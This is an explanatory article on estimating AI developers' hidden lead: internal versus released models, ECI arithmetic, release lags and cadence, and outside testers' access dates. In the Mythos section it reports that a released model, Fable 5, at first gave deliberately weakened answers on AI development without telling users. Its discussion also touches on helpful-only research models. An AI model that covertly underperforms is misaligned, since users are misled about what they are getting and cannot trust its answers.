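# Inferring rivals' unreleased AI models from public signals

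## How a model moves from training to public release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff at these companies can often use a new model months before customers can, and some models never reach customers at all. The products on sale therefore lag behind what a company can do. Rivals and outside analysts try to estimate what each company has trained but not released from clues such as release dates, anonymous tests, chip purchases and safety reports.

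An *internal model* is one that its developer has trained and can use but has not released. The *hidden margin* is how far a developer's best internal model leads its best publicly released one, in capability or in months of progress. The *release lag* is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release.

### The stages of a model's life

The developer starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because text that a program can predict takes less space to store. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in its training, and they can measure each one. Outsiders see almost none of this. Even the existence of a run is sensitive.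 *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the things competitors could learn if developers disclosed more.

A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much use as an assistant. The developer next trains it with reinforcement learning, setting it tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest assistants. During this stage, the model is still visible only to the developer's staff.

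Internal use can begin before training has ended and can last a long time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before releasing it. Employees may also get more out of a model than customers ever will. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems that can read a company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Outsiders find this stage hard to observe, according to the same paper, because a model in internal use generates none of the user reports, academic analysis, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a released model does, and news of it gets out only when the company chooses.

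Regulators know a little more than the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. The summaries are confidential. As Kwon and Casper point out, they need not include the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent checks. European rules require a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market, so a developer may never have to file one for a purely internal model.

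Safety testing overlaps with internal use. The company's own teams, sometimes with outside evaluators, check whether the model could help with an attack or might act against its instructions. Evaluators can see much that they cannot publish. The nonprofit evaluator METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that centre on tests before public release, since staff may already have used a model widely by then. It recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

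Some models then go through a restricted release, in which only selected partners get access, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer and the partners publish about the model.

After public release, any paying or free user can access the model through an app or a programming interface, or download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Rivals can start measuring the model the same day, but they may not be measuring the best version, because the developer may have settings and tools that it does not sell.

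### Four measures of a model

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because scores close to the highest achievable score no longer distinguish good models from better ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which guessing earns 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%.

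The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one, so a model scores higher for doing well on harder tests. The units are arbitrary, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at about 143 and o3, from April 2025, at about 147. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, with the same method plus its internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains.

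*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the piece of text that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69; at a probability of 0.8 the loss would be 0.22. Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity.

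Loss is available before reinforcement learning, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it has to be measured on a fixed set of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI used material from its own codebase for the 13 models whose losses it published in November 2026. Another company that used different text, or split text into pieces differently, would get different numbers for an equally good model. The commentator Mowshowitz makes this objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and adds that loss misses "at least half the picture", because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

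A model's *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (additions or multiplications) used to train it, measured in *FLOP*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion, for stricter duties. Training compute is a weaker guide to ability than it once was, because better methods get more out of each operation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

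### What counts as an internal model

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that develops it, so a model no longer counts once customers can use it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately define it by the work a model does instead. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not it is also on sale. Their definition suits a regulator worried about accidents, since a public model with unrestricted access to a company's servers can do as much damage there as a secret one. Stix and colleagues' definition is better for estimating a hidden margin, because it excludes models that customers already have.

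Kwon and Casper add the condition that a deployed system must be doing real work, not still in development. An internal model in the broad sense need not meet this condition. When an executive or a leaker mentions "the internal model", they may mean any of four different things.

An unreleased model may be an unfinished checkpoint. Engineers can measure its loss and use that to make forecasts, but it may be unable to hold a conversation.

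An unreleased model may be a research version, built to answer a question, with no plan to sell it. A common type is the "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers can also let a model use far more computation per question than a customer would pay for, which can raise its scores well above those it gets in ordinary use. Impressive results obtained this way are real, but a product that can match them may be a long way off.

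An unreleased model may be a tool that staff use every day. It needs to be useful, but it doesn't have to be polished or cheap to run, because employees will put up with rough edges and slow answers if it saves them time. It may have fewer safeguards than a public model. It also tends to lack a fixed version. Kwon and Casper note that a company can keep fine-tuning it because no customers depend on stable behaviour. Outsiders trying to work out when it was finished may therefore be looking for a date that doesn't exist.

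An unreleased model may be a release candidate, with refusal training, content filters and a running cost the company can afford at scale. Stix and colleagues observe that safeguards often reduce capability. A release candidate can therefore be somewhat weaker than the model staff use internally, even when both come from the same pretraining run.

A rumour that a company "has" a much stronger model is consistent with all four. If the model is a release candidate, customers may have it within weeks, which would shrink the company's hidden lead. If it is a costly research version, the company may have shown that something is possible but not yet be able to use the model for much.

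### Why developers hold models back

Models are released some time after training partly because testing takes time. A developer has to look for dangerous capabilities, fix what it finds and then check the fixes, and the model can be useful to staff throughout.

The cost of running a model can delay its release for longer. Each answer uses computing time on scarce chips, and larger models generally use more of it. A company might give a few hundred researchers a model that it could not afford to offer to millions of people. It may instead release a distilled version, a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs, and keep the original in-house.

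Sometimes a developer delays release because it thinks the model is unsafe. Stix and colleagues cite Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech-generating model, which was finished in late 2022 but not made available until early 2024. They regard the delay as commendable caution.

For rivals, the most important reason a company might withhold a model is research advantage. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its owner might earn more by using it to speed up research than by serving customers with it, and selling it would let competitors speed up too. Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that these incentives could lead companies to cut back on releases and eventually keep their best systems to themselves. They acknowledged having little evidence, and the record since then is mixed. Anthropic's releases in 2026 included Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, which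 does not look like a cutback. But it has also kept back some models, including Model 2, which it intends for internal use only, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Outsiders can't tell from a lab's long silence why it hasn't released a model. An analyst who assumes that testing is slow will expect a release soon, while one who assumes that the lab is keeping the model private for a research advantage will expect the gap between its internal and public models to grow.

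### Who makes the estimates, and why a pause depends on them

Rival developers have the most at stake and know from experience how long each stage of training takes, but they still have to guess about unreleased models. When Anthropic published a comparison of its models with OpenAI's in December 2026, it could score GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can use. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic had no ECI figure for the unreleased model that OpenAI had included in its own charts two weeks earlier.

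Evaluators such as METR see more than rivals do, but the developer limits their access. Those limits may loosen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Forecasters need to know how far internal models are ahead of public ones, because predictions about AI go wrong if they start from an outdated model. *My picture of the present in AI*, for instance, estimates the abilities of the best public models and the best internal ones separately. Journalists collect leaks and question staff. Hobbyists and independent analysts work from whatever material they can find, some of which is surprisingly useful. Anthropic first published its AECI scores only as points on a plot, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical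 consultant, recovers the numbers from that plot.

The gap between a rival's internal and public models affects whether a developer can slow down without falling behind. Suppose that company A's best internal model is three months ahead of anything company B has released. If B has nothing better in-house, A can pause for six weeks and keep half its lead. If B's internal model is two months ahead of its public one, A's true lead is one month, and the same pause puts A two weeks behind. Overrating a rival is also harmful, because a company will keep racing when it had room to pause. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. OpenAI had just published its loss figures in the hope of agreeing common limits, although Pachocki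 acknowledged that they give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve, which included three unreleased models. The one with the lowest loss was the strongest model that Anthropic was then using internally.

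## Ways to define and measure a developer's unseen lead

A developer's unseen lead on a given day is the score of the best model its staff can use minus the score of the best model it has released publicly. The figure needs a date because it rises when training produces a better model and falls when the company releases one.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's staff start using Model A, which scores 160 on the ECI, on 1 January. On 1 April they get Model B, which scores 167. The laboratory releases Model A on 1 May. On 1 July, with Model B still unreleased, its unseen lead is 7 points.

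Model A's release lag was four months and would have been the same whatever Model B had scored. A long release lag is therefore weak evidence of a large margin. A company that releases models slowly and carefully has no margin the day after a release if it has nothing newer in-house.

The gap between two developers' public models also differs from an unseen lead. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI scores at 161.71. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, scores 155.93. OpenAI's public lead was therefore almost 6 points, but this leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, then in restricted release, and anything OpenAI had in-house.

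The margin is also different from a lead in research speed, though people confuse the two. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's assessment that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before. That figure compares Anthropic with its own past, and a company can double its speed while still trailing a rival. Anthropic's proposed measurements for tracking the pace of development cover how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, but they don't measure how far ahead of its rivals a company is either.

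Faster engineering adds to a developer's lead over time, but *My picture of the present in AI* explains why it speeds up overall progress much less than one might expect. Engineering is only part of the research labour, and experiments also need computing power. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

### Points, calendar months and months of progress

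The invented laboratory's margin on 1 July comes to 7 points, three calendar months or six months of progress, depending on the unit.

Points come straight from the index, which doesn't run out of room at the top as a single benchmark does. Calendar months count real time. The laboratory has had something better than Model A since 1 April, which was three months ago. Months of progress are the time the frontier normally takes to gain that many points:

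months of progress = score gap ÷ score gain per month

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That is 1.17 points a month, or 7 points every six months. The laboratory made six months' worth of progress in the three months from January to April, so its lead looks larger in months of progress than in calendar time.

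The answer depends heavily on the slope, which is the rate of gain in the denominator. Here is the same 7-point gap at four rates. The rates of 14 and 6 are Epoch AI's, and the other two are invented.

| Slope taken from | Points per year | Points per month | A 7-point gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| A long average across both periods (invented) | 10 | 0.83 | 8.4 |
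| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 1.17 | 6.0 |
| One laboratory's own recent pace (invented) | 21 | 1.75 | 4.0 |

An analyst can pick the first row to make a rival look far ahead, or the last row to downplay the threat.

The data narrow the choice of growth curve but don't settle it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit for prediction was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the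 answers, so a slope taken from them may be too steep for other kinds of work. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a single break in April 2024, with growth 90% faster after it.

Slopes measured over short periods are less reliable. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 in June 2026, only 0.77 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, and the record still stood in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. At the slope for those four months or so, the 7-point gap would equal more than three years of progress.

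The method is also circular, because the slope comes from public models. If developers begin to hold back more of their best work, the public frontier rises more slowly than the real one, and dividing by the public slope exaggerates the margin. It is probably safest to use the long trend since September 2024 for every developer and report a range.

The scores also change over time. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35 in the data behind a comparison that ran to late May, and at 161.71 in September. It fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift a model's score even when that model's own data haven't changed. The revision of 2.4 points equals two months of progress, which is a lot when the whole margin may be only a few months.

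### Reading the lead from dates

An analyst can avoid choosing a slope by finding when the leading side last had the trailing side's score. Epoch AI does this to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the top-scoring model was not significantly better. They counted the days since then and averaged the results, which gave a lag of four months.

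To test whether an older leader was "not significantly better" than an open model, the researchers redrew the benchmark results at random many times, allowing repeats, and recalculated every model's score each time. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these draws. This rule is generous, and when the researchers instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

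Over the same period the average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is almost seven months. The same two groups of models are four, six or seven months apart depending on the method, and all three calculations are arithmetically correct. An estimate of a lead in months is hard to interpret unless its author explains the method.

For the invented laboratory, the dating method gives three months, because 1 April was the last day on which Model A was as good as anything in-house. An outsider couldn't have worked that out in July, because the method requires a dated history of the leading side's models. Epoch AI has one for closed models because their release dates are public, but only the developer knows when each internal model arrived. Outsiders can apply the method once the company has released Model B and disclosed when staff began using it. Until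 then, they have to estimate the score gap and divide it by the rate at which scores improve.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is also how far open models lag behind publicly available closed models. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so the gap between the best open and best internal models is larger. An analyst can calculate that larger gap by adding the hidden margin to the open–closed gap, if both use the same unit.

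### When a rival is ahead in private

A company that leads in public wants to know whether a competitor has quietly overtaken it. The condition is:

rival's hidden margin > leader's public lead + leader's own hidden margin

By definition, the score of a company's best internal model is its public score plus its hidden margin. A rival that trails publicly therefore has the better internal model only if its hidden margin exceeds the leader's by more than the gap between their public scores.

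All three terms must be in the same unit, either ECI points or months of progress calculated with a single slope. Calendar months can't be added meaningfully, because one company may advance a lot in three months and another hardly at all. If all three terms are in ECI points, the slope doesn't affect the comparison, since dividing both sides by the same number cannot change which is larger. The slope matters when an analyst has the public lead in points but has guessed the rival's margin in months, perhaps from its past release lags, because a poor choice of slope can then reverse the result.

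The leader knows its own margin and can test the rival's public models, so nearly all its uncertainty is about the rival's margin. An outside analyst has to estimate both margins. Errors in the same direction partly cancel, because the comparison depends only on the difference between the two margins.

### Hard cases

A laboratory could have a large unseen lead in mathematics and none in general, so an estimate should name the field. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. Its separate scores for mathematics and software help. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a model with a general score of 160 would. Some models have no score to use, such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI's data lists as unreleased and without an ECI score.

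A model that is too expensive to sell still counts toward the margin, because the margin measures what the developer can do and its own staff can use the model. But a company that can run the model on only a handful of problems a week gets far less from the same margin than one that can give it to every researcher, so the estimate should include a rough idea of the running cost.

The hidden margin is measured from the best model any customer can get, so it also includes models in restricted release, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. "Hidden" is a slightly odd word for Mythos Preview, since its existence was public, and Stix and colleagues would not call a model internal once outside partners can use it. Rivals had much less evidence about any better model that Anthropic kept entirely in-house.

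The hardest case is one model run with far more computation on each question. GPT-5.5 Pro is a version of GPT-5.5 that works this way. It was 3 points above the ordinary version in Epoch AI's September data, or about two and a half months of progress, but only 1.1 points above it in the spring data. Part of what looks like a newer model may therefore just be the effect of extra computation. The fairest comparison gives the internal and public models the same amount of computation per question. Where that isn't possible, an analyst should at least use the strongest public setting as the baseline. Otherwise a company with no internal model could appear to have a hidden lead just by running its public one for longer.

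### The objection that capability has no true scale

All of this arithmetic assumes that a point represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that it doesn't, for the ECI or any other measure of AI. Subtracting one score from another is meaningful only on an interval scale, where every unit is the same amount of the thing being measured, as with degrees Celsius. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, had already objected that people do mathematics on benchmark scores whose units are too loosely defined to support it.

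The ECI rests on this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch AI infers *C* from the scores. With α set to 1, a model scoring 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model scoring 27% is one unit below it, so their capabilities differ by three units. Lewis points out that this gap depends on the shape of the curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the data just as well and would space the models differently.

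Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because a different curve would change only fine detail, such as the gap between neighbouring releases. The problem is more serious for hidden margins, which are often about the size of that gap.

The apparent acceleration in 2024, from 6 to 14 points a year, may come partly from the benchmarks used to measure it. Designers build benchmarks that separate the models of the day, and since 2024 many new ones have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, but calls the evidence for this explanation "far from conclusive".

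Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the scale as linear in its guide to the index, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

The apparent size of a lead depends on the metric. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, it was 5 points, or about four months of progress. Equal falls in pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed using to pace development, also need not be equal gains in ability.

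Despite this objection, models can still be ranked. If one model beats another across many tests, it is probably better, however the scale is spaced. Lewis also accepts that people can roughly rank gaps by size, so it still makes sense to call one developer's margin large and another's small. He adds that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in some absurd distortion of it, though not nearly close enough to treat the ECI's intervals as real.

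The dating method is more robust than division. Finding the last day on which the frontier was no better than a given model requires only knowing which model is better, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the date. The private comparison between two companies is also about order, meaning whose best internal model is stronger, but outsiders can't test the two models side by side and have to add up estimated distances instead.

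Lewis recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones wherever possible. To measure an unseen lead, an analyst could estimate how many more software flaws a rival's internal model can find than its public one, or how much longer a task it can finish unaided. These estimates are narrower than a general lead in months, but outsiders can check them when the model is released.

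## What release dates reveal

Developers announce their release dates, so these are the easiest evidence to collect about how far their unreleased models are ahead of their released ones. An analyst who knows how long a developer usually takes to release a model after building it can use the expected dates of its next releases to estimate what it has today.

### A simple model of cadence and lag

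Suppose a developer releases a better model every *R* months (the release cadence), and its staff start using each one *L* months before release (the release lag). Staff already have every model due out in the next *L* months, so on average they are *L*/*R* generations ahead of customers.

If a developer releases a model every four months (*R* = 4), on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September, and staff get each model two months early (*L* = 2), they get the May model on 1 March. They have nothing better than the public model in January and February, and are one generation ahead in March and April. This pattern repeats with each release, so the developer is one generation ahead half the time.

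With *R* = 2 and *L* = 5, the developer is always two or three generations ahead. Releases now fall on 1 January, 1 March, 1 May and 1 July. On 1 January staff already have the March and May models, so the developer is two generations ahead. Staff get the July model on 1 February, which puts the developer three ahead until the March model is released. The pattern repeats every two months.

The second developer seems to be five times as far ahead, but its generations are smaller. If progress is steady, each generation is worth *R* months of progress, so the cadence cancels out:

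average margin = (*L*/*R*) × *R* = *L*

| Cadence *R* (months) | Lag *L* (months) | Generations ahead | Average generations ahead | Average margin (months of progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 | 5 |

The best internal model today is the one that customers will have *L* months from now. An analyst can therefore estimate a developer's internal score today by extending the trend in its public scores *L* months into the future.

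Release cadence still affects when a lab has a hidden margin. In the first example, the margin is zero for two months after each release and four months of progress for the two months before the next. The day an analyst picks matters much less when releases are frequent. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counts 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and finds that the gaps between releases have shrunk since. With a six-month lag, and leaving out GPT-3.5, the model implies that OpenAI had no hidden margin for the first 23 of those months and a margin of 29 months of progress for the last six.

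Outsiders can see *R* on a calendar, but they can't see *L*. The model also assumes steady progress, a constant lag and the eventual release of every AI model the developer builds. None of these assumptions held for Anthropic in 2026.

### Release lags on record

Developers seldom publish when staff began using a model, so most recorded lags before release start from some other event. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release. Stix and colleagues count six months, starting from when the model was available in-house. An analyst who treats the end of pretraining as the start of internal use will tend to overstate the lag.

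Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to date. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and Amodei did not say which version or stage of training he meant. The lag between training and release could be anywhere from two to nine months.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic writes that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged internal systems. Leaks aside, outsiders learned about the model on 7 April, when Anthropic announced a restricted release for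 defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. In June, it launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it describes as two configurations of one model. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the launch, notes that Fable 5 at first also gave deliberately weakened answers to questions about building advanced AI, without telling users. After protests, Anthropic made Fable 5 refuse such questions openly or pass them to a weaker model. A rival that tested Fable 5 in its first days could therefore have underrated its ability in AI development, the field that matters most to a rival.

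For the second half of 2026, the best evidence comes from the three unreleased models in Kaplan's December article, which date from August, September and November. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of them, if any, became products, but comparing their AECI scores with those of public models shows when customers first got something as good. 机器之心 reports that the August model scored 175.8 and that Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 177.4. The September model scored 181.8, which no public Claude model had matched by the beginning of December, when the best of them, Fable 5.2, stood at 179.4.

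| Model | Start | End | Time between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Redwood Research |
| GPT-4 | Available in-house | Public release, March 2023 | 6 months | Stix and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if Amodei meant the first version | Training, January to April 2024 | Public release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Amodei's remark |
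| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if Amodei meant the second version | Training, January to April 2024 | Public release, October 2024 | 6 to 9 months | Amodei's remark |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of its successor Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic, 机器之心 |
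| Unreleased Claude model, AECI 175.8 | August 2026 | Public release of Opus 5.5, September 2026 | About 1 month | 机器之心 |
| Unreleased Claude model, AECI 181.8 | September 2026 | No public Claude model as good by 4 December 2026 | More than 2 months so far | 机器之心 |

The lags range from about a month to as much as nine months, and few of them measure the same thing. Based on them, two to six months seems a reasonable guess for a developer that has published nothing.

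A release date can be uncertain. 机器之心 puts the release of Fable 5.2 in September. But 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report of 7 November on METR's assessment of Anthropic, compares Anthropic's newest unreleased model only with Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. That would be odd if a better model had been on sale for weeks. Dates can also differ by country, so the date to use is that of the first release anywhere. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK or not at all.

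### What outside testers' access adds

Another way to date a model is to find out when someone outside the company first tested it. The model must have existed by then, so the time from first access to release is its minimum age at release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published access dates. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked some of its answers by hand.

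| Model | First dated outside access | Public release | Minimum age at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
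| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

The numbers in the table depend on when each company chose to call in testers, which may be long after its own staff began using the model. They therefore don't show that release lags have shrunk to a few weeks. GPT-4o's testers started early partly because they received unfinished snapshots from different stages of training.

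Testers often had less time than the dates suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of that model twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. OpenAI's document and METR's report give different lengths for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, one 15 days and the other three weeks.

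Many companies publish no access dates, so the table may not be typical. Anthropic names METR and Epoch AI among the testers of Mythos Preview and acknowledges that the outside evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research was "severely time constrained", but it does not say how many days any tester had. An analyst who applied the 12 days for Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have estimated less than a third of the six weeks that staff had been using it.

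A common standard for testing time would make such estimates more useful. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. If every developer followed it, outsiders could assume that any new model was at least four weeks old. Of the models in the table since 2025, only GPT-5 reaches four weeks, and METR's active work on it took three. Testing may become less tied to releases. For a report earlier in 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

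### Testing the method on Mythos Preview

Judging by Anthropic's own figures, a forecast based on its past releases would have underestimated Mythos Preview. The company fitted a straight line through the AECI scores of its successive record-holders, ending with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, or five months of progress at that rate.

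On 6 April, the day before the announcement, an analyst who somehow had these scores might have guessed a lag of two months. Extending the line to 6 June would have put Anthropic's best internal model about 4.5 points above Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, the true gap was about 8 points, so the estimate would have been three months of progress too low. GPT-4's six-month lag would have given about 9 points, much closer, but only by luck. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks, and it was ahead because it was an unusually large step.

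Anthropic attributes the step to specific advances by human researchers, which it keeps secret, and concludes that AI assistance was not a significant cause. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes it to the model's greater size. Neither cause would have been visible in the dates of earlier releases. The 5.8-point figure is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

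The slope of a new trend line drawn after the jump depends heavily on where the line starts. If growth changed with Opus 4.5, the new rate is 28.8 points a year, but if it changed with Opus 4.6, the rate is 67.4. Anthropic reported speed-ups of 1.86 and 4.3 times for the two cases and warned that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. METR later estimated about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, according to 新智元. So the lower rate was about right, and the higher one would have more than doubled forecasts of later growth.

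Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. It scored only 1.0 point above the old line, which Mowshowitz describes as "almost exactly on the line". Anyone looking only at public releases would have concluded that Anthropic was progressing at its usual rate. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On that day Mythos Preview was about 4.5 AECI points ahead of the best publicly available Claude, or four months of progress at the old rate.

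Extrapolation did better later in the year. METR used the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models to make two forecasts for the next four models, three of which were unreleased at the time. The first forecast assumed that faster growth would last, and the second assumed that there had been a single jump. 新智元 puts the first forecast's error at 1.9 points and the second's at 3.9. An error of 1.9 points is less than a month of progress at the new rate, so a trend can predict internal models quite well once the analyst has the right slope. But the slope was hard to know in April, and METR could check its forecasts against scores for unreleased models. METR's report also had a table forecasting Anthropic's scores for the coming months, which Anthropic blacked out.

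### Which releases to count

The fall back to trend in April came from comparing Opus 4.7, the next Opus, with Mythos Preview, which belonged to a new and more capable product line. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 ranked it no higher overall than Fable 5, which had been on sale since June. An analyst who assumed the newest Claude was the best would have been wrong each time. Ignoring the Opus line would also have been a mistake, because Opus 5.5 outscored Fable 5.1 in September.

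The apparent cadence depends heavily on which releases the analyst counts. Anthropic made seven public releases in its Opus and Fable lines from Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 5.5 in September, or about one every five weeks. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were about two months apart. With a lag of six weeks, the five-week interval puts the company a little over one generation ahead on average, and the two-month interval puts it about 0.7 generations ahead. The average margin is six weeks of progress either way, as long as the analyst doesn't treat five weeks of improvement as equal to two months' worth.

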